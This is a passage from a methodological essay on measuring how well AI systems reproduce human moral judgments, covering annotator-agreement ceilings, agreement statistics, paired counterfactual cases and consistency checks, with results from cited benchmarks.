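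In the simplest simulation, each case is a single number, and the higher the number, the more likely an annotator is to say yes. Two simulated annotators label the same 100 test cases, and each also labels 500 training cases. A standard statistical model learns from the training labels and predicts the test labels. Over 100 runs, the model's F1 score against the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators. The formulas above predict nearly the same gap, giving 0.59 for agreement and 0.67 for the best predictor when averaged over cases like these. Both annotators followed the same rule, so the result also applies to one person who labels every case twice.

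Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by giving the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, making their answers more consistent, and letting them use a feature that the model didn't have. Different thresholds widened the model's lead, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

The hidden feature had the opposite effect. When the model always gave its most likely answer, the annotators did better than the model in only one of 27 combinations of settings. In that combination, the annotators shared a threshold, answered very consistently, and gave the hidden feature half as much weight as the visible one. When the model's answers were also noisy, the annotators did better in seven of the 27.

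Hidden features, which affect the verdicts but aren't given to the model, are common outside simulations. A preference model given only whether the user faces a deadline and has a child can't reproduce verdicts that depend on whether the draft cites the right statute. The panel members would agree with one another about the statute, and the model would score below their level of agreement.

A system that scores below the judges' agreement certainly has room to improve, since the ceiling is at least that high, but one that scores above it may or may not. Treating the agreement as the ceiling can lead researchers to replace a dataset that is still useful. According to Richie and colleagues, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen built a new dataset of word similarities in 2015 partly because systems had reached the annotators' agreement on the older ones and seemed to have no room left to improve on them.

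### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

In practice the tester doesn't know *p* and has only a few votes per case. Putting the observed vote shares into the formula makes the ceiling look too high. With three judges, for example, the larger group always has at least two-thirds of the votes, even on a case that splits the public evenly. In the example above, the true ceiling against one judge is 0.80, but three votes per case would give an estimate of 0.87 on average, and five would give 0.84.

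Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, proposed a correction they call BEST. Their main dataset contains 32,766 anecdotes from r/AmItheAsshole, with 626,714 judgments about who was in the wrong. There are five possible answers: the author, the other person, everybody, nobody, or not enough information. Half of the anecdotes have eight votes or fewer. BEST works as follows:

1. Treat the votes on each anecdote as random draws from the community's true shares. If 60% of the community would blame the author, each vote blames the author with probability 0.6. With several possible answers, the vote counts then follow a multinomial distribution.
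2. Assume that the true shares vary from one anecdote to the next according to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to one. It has one parameter per answer. Choose the parameters that make all the recorded votes most probable. The fitted distribution describes how often the community is united and how often it is split.
3. Combine this distribution with the votes on each anecdote, by adding the parameters to the vote counts. With two answers and parameters of 0.5 each, a vote of 4 to 1 becomes 4.5 to 1.5, and the expected share is 75% instead of 80%.
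4. Draw a possible set of true shares for each anecdote from the combined distribution. Let an "oracle" that knows those shares predict the most popular answer, and score it against the recorded votes. Repeat this thousands of times and average the scores.

This oracle can be wrong, unlike the one in Chen and Zhang's plot, because a small group of voters may happen to favour the less popular answer.

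Lourie and colleagues checked the method on simulated votes, where they knew the true ceiling. For macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five answers with equal weight, the estimate was off by 0.6%. With only three votes per case, the error rose to 3.1%. The method assumes that people vote independently, but Reddit users can read earlier comments before they post their own. If some of them go along with those comments, the votes agree more than people's private opinions do, and the estimated ceiling is too high for predicting those opinions.

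### How close models have come

Lourie and colleagues also collected 10,000 "dilemmas", in which crowd workers saw two one-line actions and chose the less ethical. These are the macro F1 scores on both test sets, with the better of two versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019:

| Test set | RoBERTa | Humans | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes | 0.305 | 0.490 | 0.707 |
| Dilemmas | 0.783 | 0.804 | 0.846 |

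The human score on the anecdotes is far below the estimated ceiling. Lourie and colleagues don't explain how they computed the human score, but they call human performance "misleadingly low" on ambiguous tasks, and there are two likely reasons. The first is that people who judge an anecdote give their own opinion rather than guess the majority's. In the three-case example, one more judge would match the majority of five only 77% of the time, against 87% for the best predictor. The second is that "everybody", "nobody" and "not enough information" make up three-fifths of the measure, macro F1, though together they get only about 16% of the votes. Anyone who is poor at guessing when the crowd will choose them therefore gets a low score.

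A model with a score of 0.55 on the anecdotes could thus claim to beat humans while remaining well short of what is possible.

The RoBERTa figures are now out of date. Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, tested four newer models on the anecdotes with ten styles of prompt. With its best prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer from five options 65.6% of the time. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 59% to 60%. Claude's F1 score of 0.680 can't be compared with the BEST figure of 0.707, because Thomas and colleagues weighted each answer by how common it is.

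The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. In the original test set, a baseline that always gives the same answer has a macro F1 of 0.161, which implies that "the other person" is the majority answer for about 67% of those anecdotes. If Thomas and colleagues' sample has a similar mix, always blaming the other person would be more accurate than any of the four models. Its weighted F1 would be lower than theirs, at around 0.54, so the models have learned something about the less common answers.

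None of the four models is current. The anecdotes also date from 2018 and 2019, and a newer model may have been trained on the original threads, including the verdicts. Measuring how close today's systems are to the ceiling would require new anecdotes and a score on the same measure as BEST.

### How uncertain the ceiling itself is

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) compared several ways of estimating the ceiling on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts with about 3.4 emotion labels each. With seven emotion categories, estimates of the lowest possible error rate ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the method.

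Some of the disagreement may also come from annotators misreading a text or clicking the wrong label, rather than from differences in what they think. Allowing for these mistakes reduced the lowest estimate to about 20%.

Inoshita then estimated how much of one classifier's error was unavoidable and got figures from 38% to 103%. A figure above 100% is impossible, since it would mean that the classifier made fewer errors than the best possible predictor. The only conclusion that held under all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable. That is useful to know, but it is far from enough to show that a system has reached the limit.

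Two precautions follow from this work. A tester can split the judges of each case into two groups, then estimate the ceiling from the first and score the system against the second. Otherwise the ceiling partly reflects chance variation in the same votes used to score the system. A tester can also treat a score clearly above the ceiling as a sign of a possible problem. The estimate may be wrong, the system may have seen the answers, or the ceiling and the score may use different targets, for example one judge for the ceiling and the majority for the score.

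The limit that disagreement puts on the score is easier to estimate with a panel of 25 than with a dataset that has three labels per text, because 25 votes give a fairly good estimate of the share of judges behind each answer. If collecting 25 votes on every case is impractical, a panel could collect them on a random subset and estimate the limit from those cases.

### When nearly every answer is the same

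Kappa can misrepresent how much the judges disagree, because differences on a few replies can change it greatly. Suppose two panel members each refuse 2 of 100 replies. If they refuse the same two, kappa is 1. If they share only one refusal, they agree on 98 replies and kappa is 0.49. If they share none, they still agree on 96 replies, but kappa is −0.02.

For *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) generated requests to an AI assistant that would breach professional codes of ethics, such as those for notaries or nurses, together with harmless versions of the same requests. Specialists rated how plausible each request was. In this extreme case, kappa was 0.000, although one rating accounted for 98.2% of the answers and even the two specialists who agreed least gave the same rating 94.9% of the time.

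The specialists' agreement is 94.9%, so the ceiling on the score is at least that high, even with a kappa of zero. Kappa is zero because chance alone would produce about this much agreement, so the agreement is hardly any evidence that the specialists can pick out the exceptions.

Anichkov and colleagues relied mainly on another measure, Gwet's AC1. When there are two possible answers, it estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where *q* is the average share of cases that get one of them. The two members with no refusals in common would have an AC1 of 0.96. On one of the questions in *TenetBench*, a model grader and the human specialists had an AC1 of 0.980 and a kappa of 0.545.

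AC1 has the opposite weakness. If a member refuses 2 of 100 replies, a system that allows everything gets an AC1 of 0.98 against that member and a kappa of 0. For an operator worried about the two bad replies, kappa is less misleading. It is safest to report both raw agreement and how many of the refusals the system caught. With only two refusals, that count means little, so the tester should look for more cases that the panel is likely to refuse.

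### Breaking the score down by agreement

An overall score combines cases where the judges agree and cases where they are so divided that nobody could do well. Suppose two systems each miss 12 of the 60 held-out cases. The first misses only cases that split the panel 13 to 12, and the second misses only cases that the panel decided unanimously. Both have the same accuracy, but the second is a much worse guide to what the panel thinks.

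Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, sorted their results this way. Up to five people rated each machine-written reply in a dialogue, for example on whether it was a reasonable thing to say next. A model grader then rated the same replies, and the researchers counted how often it gave the raters' most common answer:

| Largest group of matching raters | Grader answering yes or no | Grader using a 1–5 scale |
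|---|---|---|
| Two of five (a plurality) | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| Three or four of five (a majority) | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| All five | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The grader did best where people agreed, but all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The bottom row is the most informative because disagreement among the raters can't explain many errors there. The grader with the five-point scale still missed the unanimous answer 37% of the time, and most of those errors must come from the grader or its instructions. In the top row, a low score may be close to the best possible. These are ratings of dialogue quality, and the pattern may differ for moral or political verdicts, although Russo and colleagues found the same pattern on moral dilemmas.

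When the judges are a sample, the ceiling is slightly below 100% even for unanimous cases, because five people will sometimes all say yes to a case that a fifth of the public would reject. In the three-case example, a sixth judge would agree with a unanimous five about 93% of the time.

Some studies avoid the problem by dropping contested cases before they start. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, kept only posts from r/AmItheAsshole on which at least 70% of the votes agreed. This made sense because they were testing whether swapping the characters' genders changes a model's verdict, and ambiguous cases would have confused the comparison. In a test of fidelity, the same filter would make the system look better than it is. If the tester drops the 60–40 cases from the example, the ceiling against one judge rises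 from 0.80 to 0.90, and the score is likely to rise with it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) warns that models can look aligned with people on clear cases and diverge sharply on contested ones, which a test without contested cases would miss.

### Whether a majority is the right target

If judges disagree because they hold different values, a faithful system should reproduce that disagreement too. Scoring against the majority then encourages developers to ignore the other judges. This is a serious objection to treating disagreement as a nuisance that lowers the score, as the discussion has so far.

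*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) offers some evidence that judges often see the same thing in a case but draw the line in different places. It examines HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators labelled posts and highlighted the words that justified their labels, and concentrates on posts near the boundary between "hate" and "offensive". When two annotators labelled such a post differently, their highlights still overlapped substantially 73% of the time, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. If careless reading caused the disagreement, the highlights would probably diverge.

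The label also depends on how the judges' answers are counted. In *TenetBench*, three specialists checked whether replies to the harmless requests broke the relevant code. The violation rate was 13.6% when an adjudicator settled disagreements, 18.9% under majority vote with the adjudicator breaking only ties, and 21.3% when every specialist's answer was counted separately. A system tuned to match one of these counts would look too strict or too lenient when scored against another.

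The natural reply to the objection is to have the system predict the spread of answers. A system that predicts "60% allow, 40% refuse" still reports the minority view, and the tester can check its percentages against the judges' actual answers. Lourie and colleagues recommend this for any task on which people naturally divide. The operator still has to allow or refuse each reply, but can see how many members the decision overrules.

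It also seems possible to improve predictions of the spread. Russo and colleagues found that people explained their moral verdicts with a wide range of values, while models mostly used a few. The ten most common values made up 35% of those people mentioned and 82% of those models mentioned. When the researchers prompted models with sets of values that people tend to cite on the topic, alignment with the human spread improved by 64%. Telling a model to answer as someone of a particular age and gender did not help, and gave slightly worse results than a plain prompt to the best models.

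*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports less encouraging results. Training on the spread of labels, or on each annotator's labels separately, did not make models more accurate on the boundary posts. One model did become appropriately uncertain about them, but the paper rejects this as a solution because a model that is uncertain and inaccurate isn't fit for use. That seems too harsh. When judges split evenly between two labels, no system can reliably match one label, so accuracy is the wrong measure of progress. Knowing which posts divide people is still useful to an operator who refers contested ones to a human.

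One drawback of predicting the spread is that it takes more judges. If 60% of the public would allow a reply and the tester asks five people, the share who say "allow" will differ from 60% by 17 percentage points on average. Even a perfect prediction would seem off by that much. With 25 people, the average gap is 8 points.

The spread can also hide a consistent minority. If the same five of the 25 members refuse every reply about eviction and the other 20 allow them all, the spread is 80–20 on every case. It is also 80–20 if a different five refuse each time. When the same five always refuse, a system that follows the majority is wrong about them every time, and a test on the spread alone can't reveal it. To detect this, the tester has to score the predictions for each member separately.

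Even then, the members with unusual views are likely to get the worst predictions. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) looked at systems that predict individual annotators instead of a consensus. The systems tended to make larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with the others. The number of answers an annotator had given made no significant difference, so asking the dissenters to label more cases may not be enough. An average over 25 members can look good even if the system fails the same five people each time, so a tester should also report the scores of the members who dissent most often.

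## Pairs of cases that differ in one feature

An average over cases can also hide a consistent failure. Suppose the 60 held-out cases include three pairs. In each pair, both draft replies tell a tenant to stop paying rent, and they differ only in whether the cited statute is still in force. The panel allows the reply if the statute is in force and refuses it otherwise. A system that ignores the statute's status gives both replies the same verdict, so it gets one of the two right. If it also gets the other 54 cases right, it scores 57 out of 60, or 95%, even though it gets one case wrong in every pair.

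A nearest-case vote is likely to fail in this way because changing a word or two barely alters the numbers that represent a text. The software retrieves nearly the same precedents for both versions, so the vote comes out the same.

### Pair accuracy and shifts

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs on which the system matches the judges' verdict for both versions. A system that is right on 80% of the individual cases in the pairs can have a pair accuracy anywhere from 60%, if no pair contains two mistakes, to 80%, if every pair with a mistake contains two. Guessing at random between two answers gives 25%.

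If the judges reverse their verdict in every test pair, a system could do well by reversing its own verdict whenever anything changes. The tester therefore also needs pairs where the judges' verdict stays the same, and should report the scores for the two kinds of pairs separately.

Many changes move opinion without reversing the majority. If 90% of the panel allows one version of a case and 60% allows the other, the majority verdict is the same, but support has fallen by a third. A system that predicts 95% and then 93% gets both majority verdicts right but misses nearly all of this drop. The tester can catch this by comparing the judges' shift with the system's. The judges' shift is the share who allow the altered version minus the share who allow the original (here −30 percentage points), and the system's shift is the same difference in its predictions (−2 points).

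Measuring shifts also helps when a verdict flips too easily. A system whose prediction is 51% will reverse its verdict after a tiny change, so the reversal is weak evidence of how strongly the system responds to the altered feature. Sauter and Schirmer therefore report three figures for each model: the average shift, how often the preferred answer flips, and how many of the original predictions were close to 50%.

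### Where the method comes from

Researchers in language processing developed paired cases for tasks where people mostly agree on the answer. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowd workers edited negative film reviews to make them positive, and positive ones to make them negative, without making unnecessary changes. One classifier trained on the original reviews was right on 79.3% of the original test reviews but only 55.7% of the edited ones. After training on both kinds, it was right on 81.7% and 92.0%, respectively. If the same holds for moral verdicts, a panel should decide some pairs for training and others to withhold for testing.

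In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) altered test cases from ten existing datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. Models scored up to 25% lower on the altered cases. They also defined a stricter version of pair accuracy, which credits a model for a group of altered cases only if it gets all of them right.

Two pieces of their advice apply here. Test authors should write the changes without looking at a model's mistakes, because otherwise the test measures that model's quirks. Such a test can reveal failures but can't confirm success, because a system that passes every altered case in the test may still fail on one that nobody thought to write.

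### Thirty moral scenarios and their twins

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. They took this as a sign that models might stand in for participants in some psychological studies. Schröder and colleagues re-examined this result in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, published in August 2025, using the reworded items mentioned earlier. They wrote a reworded version of each of 30 of the scenarios.

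They recruited 400 Americans, kept the 374 who passed an attention check, and randomly assigned each person to rate either the originals or the rewordings. The scale ran from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models received the same instructions and some example ratings, and rated both the originals and the rewordings ten times. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that its developers trained to predict human behaviour, using about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments.

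These are three of the pairs, with average ratings before and after the change:

| Action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |

And these are the overall results, where the average shift is the size of the gap between the two versions' ratings, ignoring direction:

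| | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, rewordings | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's ratings of the originals correlated at 0.54 with other people's ratings of the rewordings. Anyone who ignored the changes and reused the original human ratings would therefore have scored 0.54, so a correlation of about 0.5 is little evidence that a model took the changes into account. The two GPT models did no better than this baseline. Llama and Centaur did slightly better, though with only 30 pairs the difference may be luck.

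The near-perfect correlations on the originals are also less impressive than they look, because people rated almost all of these actions as either clearly good or clearly bad. Going by the published averages, a program that gave every good action one score and every bad action another would have correlated with people's ratings at 0.99. The study that Ohio State University describes found that people's average ratings across its 60 situations took 57 different values, while one model used only nine scores and the other 16. A model that uses so few scores will often give the same score to two cases that people rate differently.

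The published averages also allow a rough calculation of pair accuracy. People's average rating changed sign between the two cases in eight of the 30 pairs, though two of those changes were so small that they may be chance. GPT-4o-mini's rating changed sign in none of the eight, so its pair accuracy on them was zero. But when each rating is counted separately, leaving out one item that people rated at exactly zero, GPT-4o-mini's rating had the same sign as people's in 51 of 59 cases (86%).

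### How far the result goes

Odd wording can't fully explain GPT-4o-mini's failures, because it also failed on ordinary sentences, such as the one about rightfully convicted prisoners. Some of the rewordings are very strange, though. In one, Person X closes an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in, and in another, Person X rescues a tree from an injured kitten. A reader might reasonably suspect a typing error and rate the sentence that the writer probably meant, although the instructions told both people and models that odd wording was not a mistake.

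People also disagreed more about the rewordings. The standard deviation of their ratings, averaged over the 30 items, rose from about 1.6 points to 2.2. Some participants may themselves have overlooked the changes. Helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, instead of across it, got an average rating of 1.76, which is hard to explain otherwise. Roughly 187 people rated each version, so the averages are accurate to within about a third of a point, and the disagreement doesn't account for gaps of three or four points. But it does mean that the average describes many participants' ratings poorly, and that a test of individual predictions could give different results.

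The evidence against Llama and Centaur is weaker than the evidence against the GPT models. Ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for Centaur, compared with 0.54 for people, but neither model's correlation differed significantly from people's after correction for multiple tests. A second analysis did find that the line relating original to reworded ratings differed significantly between people and each model.

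The largest limitation is that Schröder and colleagues wrote the rewordings to test their prediction that models would miss changes of this kind. This is a legitimate way to look for a failure, but it can't show how often the failure would occur in ordinary chatbot use, where few questions differ from a famous question by one word.

None of the four models is current, and there seems to be no published rerun of the 30 pairs on models from 2026. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate* (2025) discusses the result alongside more favourable simulation studies but doesn't retest it. A current model would very probably detect that the traps are for rats, but it is less certain that its rating would then change as much as people's. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study which found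 that training a raw language model to be an assistant makes it worse at imitating people, and that the effect grows with each generation. If that is right, a model that detects such details more reliably won't automatically match people's ratings more closely.

### Who decides whether a change matters

Whoever writes a pair usually has a view on whether the change should alter the verdict, and that view can be wrong. In one of Schröder and colleagues' pairs, Person X drives an hour out of their way to give a friend a lift in one version and a second out of their way in the other. The rewording was supposed to change the meaning substantially, but people rated the two actions almost identically, at 3.14 and 3.01. GPT-4o-mini also rated them almost identically, at 3.78 and 3.76. A tester who expected the ratings to differ would have marked the model wrong, even though people treated the two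 actions alike too.

The same applies to changes that the author considers irrelevant. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) added unrelated stories, incidental details or old chat histories to 1,000 moral cases and asked eight models to list the morally relevant features. The models listed more or fewer features after the additions, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. Two experts had checked a sample of the cases with added details and agreed almost completely that the details were irrelevant.

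That design avoids the expense of collecting human answers and seems reasonable for measuring moral sensitivity in general. But a test of fidelity needs answers from the original judges. Even if experts say a detail should make no difference, it might still sway those judges, and a system that ignores it would then mispredict their answers.

*The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the narrator of a personal conflict adds a sentence admitting that they have reacted badly in similar situations before. The added sentence changed 12.1% of model verdicts. Because the admission is evidence about the narrator's behaviour, some human judges would surely change their verdicts too. We would need human verdicts on both versions of each case to tell whether 12.1% is too many, too few or about right.

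The tester writes the pairs, then waits until the panel has judged both versions before sorting them into reversals and non-reversals. An operator may not want a system that copies reactions the panel members would be embarrassed to admit, but that is an objection to fidelity as a goal, not to the test.

### Why pairs need more judges

A shift is the difference between two measurements, and both are noisy. If one group of *n* judges rates the original and another group of *n* rates the altered version, and individual answers have a standard deviation of *s* in both groups, the standard error of the shift is

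√(s²/n + s²/n) = √2 × s/√n

The standard error of the difference between the two versions' ratings is about 1.4 times that of a single rating from *n* judges. Reducing it to the single-rating level takes 2*n* judges for each version, or 4*n* in total.

A panel of 25 is small for measuring how much changing one feature shifts judgments. If 13 members judge one version and 12 the other, and opinion is near 60–40, the standard error of the shift is about 20 percentage points, so only a shift of around 40 points would be clearly distinguishable from noise.

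Having all 25 members judge both versions cancels out stable differences between strict and lenient members. Suppose eight members allow the original and refuse the altered version, one does the reverse, and 16 give the same answer twice. The approval rate is then 28 percentage points lower for the altered version, with a standard error of about 11 points. However, members may recognise the case. Some will then repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent, and others will look for the difference and give it more weight than they otherwise would. Putting other cases and a few weeks between the two versions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

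Noise can also create false reversals. Suppose 55% of a large population would allow either version of a case, and the tester asks 25 people about one version and a different 25 about the other. The two majorities will differ more than 40% of the time, even though the change makes no difference to anybody. A system that correctly gives both versions the same verdict would then lose points. Testers can limit this by counting a pair as a reversal only if clear majorities give the two versions opposite verdicts, and by using separate groups of judges to select the pairs and to score the system.

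### Which features move people and models

With many altered cases, a tester can see which features change the judges' answers and whether the same features change the system's. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt, collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers, 144 about what caused an event and 62 about whether an action was morally permissible. The researchers asked 25 people for a yes or no on each story. Experts marked features such as whether the harm was inevitable, and the researchers compared the average answers for stories with and without each feature.

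People were about 25 percentage points more likely to say that something caused an outcome if it was abnormal. In the moral stories, people were less willing to permit harm that required personal force, such as pushing someone, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the only models that shared this tendency. People also tolerated harm more when it was a side effect than when it was the means to a good end, a distinction no model clearly made. These models are long out of date. The method is also looser than a paired test, because stories with and without a feature often come from different experiments and differ in other ways.

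Sauter and Schirmer compared matched versions of dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three altered versions of each dilemma with the same two actions, and the researchers reviewed them. For the hostage dilemma, one version adds that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family".

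Their 132 participants each saw one version of each of 20 dilemmas. The share choosing to break the rule rose by 12.2 points when the person affected was someone close, 10.5 points with the emotional detail, and 8.3 points with the stated consequences. Nearly all of the 22 models also chose to break the rule more often, mostly by 5 to 15 points, but for the majority the stated consequences had the largest effect. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering changed its average shifts by at most 1.4 points.

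Sauter and Schirmer conclude that people and models respond most strongly to different changes. The 95% intervals for the three human shifts run from 5 to 19 points, 4 to 18 and 4 to 13, so the true order for people could easily be different. The models' averages also come from the full collection of dilemmas, not just the 20 that people answered.

A second finding concerns individual dilemmas. Matching people on the original versions turned out to be a poor guide to matching their shifts. The table gives the number of original dilemmas on which three of the models matched people, and the correlation between each model's shifts and people's:

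| Model | Originals matched | Consequences | Emotional detail | Someone close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 13 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 20 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 7 of 20 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Noise in the human answers, rather than a failure of the models, may explain much of why the correlations are low. Dividing 132 people among four versions leaves about 33 for each. By the formula above, the standard error of the human shift on a single dilemma is then about 12 points, as large as the average shifts. For the versions with stated consequences, the human shifts varied between dilemmas with a standard deviation of about 11 points, roughly what sampling noise alone would produce. Even perfect predictions of how much each change moves people in general might have scored close to zero on those versions.

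The study is good evidence that all three kinds of change shift people's judgments on average, but much weaker evidence about which model best matches those shifts. With 187 people per version, as in Schröder and colleagues' study, the standard error would fall to about 5 points.

### One change often brings others

Replacing strangers with "your family" changes more than closeness, because parents have duties to their children that they don't have to strangers, and most people would know their own family's wishes. The version that mentions further crimes gives the reader a new reason to kill the gang's leader, although Sauter and Schirmer meant only to make existing consequences explicit. In the panel's cases, changing a tenant's age from 30 to 75 may also suggest a fixed income, poor health and fewer places to move to.

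Judges may infer other differences between the cases from the one feature that was changed. The tester can still measure pair accuracy, because the judges and the system read the same two texts and their verdicts can be compared on both. But these inferences can mislead a tester who tries to explain the result. Suppose the panel becomes stricter when the tenant is 75, and the tester concludes that age matters. If the members were really thinking about income, a system built on that conclusion will be wrong about a wealthy 75-year-old.

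One remedy is to state in both versions the facts a judge would otherwise be likely to infer, for example by giving the two tenants the same income and health. Another is to make the same change in several quite different cases, so that the side effects vary while the feature of interest stays the same. Neither isolates the feature perfectly, because a change can usually be made in more than one way. When Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit the same film review towards the same verdict, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average.

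A model's judgments can match people's for different reasons, and so can the way those judgments shift when one feature of a case changes. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) examined how judgments of whistleblowers depend on the channel they use to disclose wrongdoing. Five models broadly reproduced some of the patterns in people's judgments, but they attributed more public spirit and less hostility to the whistleblowers than people did. In four of the five, judgments of a whistleblower's character also depended less than people's did on whether the motive seemed competitive.

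## Consistency checks made without the judges

A paired test needs the panel's verdict on both versions of every case. Testers often skip collecting these verdicts and check only whether the system's own verdicts are consistent with each other. A program can reword 10,000 questions overnight and count how often the system changes its answer.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) explains how to find errors when nobody can tell whether a model's output is right, for instance when it evaluates a chess position better than any person could. If the model gives two incompatible outputs, at least one must be wrong. The same reasoning applies to cases the panel hasn't decided.

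### What a flip proves

Suppose a tester rewords *N* cases in ways that make no difference to the panel, so that the panel would give both versions of each case the same yes-or-no verdict. The system flips, meaning that it gives the two versions different verdicts, on a share *f* of the pairs. In each of those pairs, exactly one of its two verdicts matches the panel's. In the other pairs, both verdicts are right or both are wrong. If *w* is the share of all pairs in which both are wrong, the system makes *fN* + 2*wN* errors in 2*N* verdicts, so

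error rate = f/2 + w

Since *w* can be anything from 0 to 1 − *f*, the error rate is at least f/2 and at most 1 − f/2:

| Flip rate | Lowest possible error | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

A high flip rate therefore proves that the system is often wrong, but a low one doesn't prove that it is accurate, since a system that refuses every reply never flips. With more than two possible verdicts, the lower limit on the error rate still holds, but the upper limit rises to 100% because both verdicts in a flipped pair may be wrong.

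Wrong answers that never flip are common. Zhang and Gondara (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two families of models on financial questions with known answers, varying the questions in ten ways. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, and 77.7% of those were identical across every variant. A tester who looked only for flips would therefore have missed about 47% of the wrong answers.

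### Rewording the case or the prompt

*The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models* tests four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. The researchers had another model alter the posts while keeping the conflict the same. They also changed only how they asked for a verdict on 100 unaltered posts.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
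| Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Retelling in the first person, without the forum's own jargon | 21.3% |
| Retelling in the third person | 27.3% |
| Same post, explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same post, instructions moved to the message that sets a model's general behaviour | 22.5% |
| Same post, no instructions at all | 55.0% |

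The last figure is the least reliable. Without instructions, the models gave free-form advice, and another model had to infer a verdict from it. When two people inferred verdicts from a sample of the responses, they agreed only 66.1% of the time.

Some verdicts would have changed even without any edits. When the models judged each original post three times, the verdicts weren't all the same for 8.3% of posts, and the paper treats the effect of the small edits as within this noise. That comparison makes the models look more consistent than they are, because three verdicts are more likely to include a disagreement than one new verdict is to differ from the usual one. If each unstable post has two competing verdicts, the comparable noise is between one-third and two-thirds of 8.3%, or roughly 3% to 6%, so the small edits probably did cause some flips.

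The two kinds of retelling together changed 24.3% of verdicts. By the formula, the models were wrong on at least 12% of these texts if the forum's members would have given both versions the same verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and found the core conflict intact in all of them, but the members might still have judged the two versions differently, because readers may reasonably trust a neutral account more than one from a person defending their own conduct.

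Changing the prompt avoids this problem, because the post stays the same and there is only one set of human answers to match. A flip rate of 22.8% therefore means that the average error under the two prompts is at least 11.4%. This applies only to the 100 posts, which the researchers chose in equal numbers from four kinds of verdict. Verdicts that shared the blame or cleared everyone were much less stable than the most common verdict, that the other person was at fault, so an ordinary mix of posts would probably have produced fewer flips.

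Reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a similar test. All the models in the study are now old, and current ones may be more consistent.

### Swapping the order of the options

Few people would defend a moral verdict that depends on which option came first, so swapping the options is a cleaner test than retelling the story. But developers can improve a model's score on this test without improving its judgments. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. In each one, a character had two duties and could not fulfil both. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, compared them in pairs, and received a reward that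 depended on which ones it preferred and not on human verdicts.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places (680 ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |

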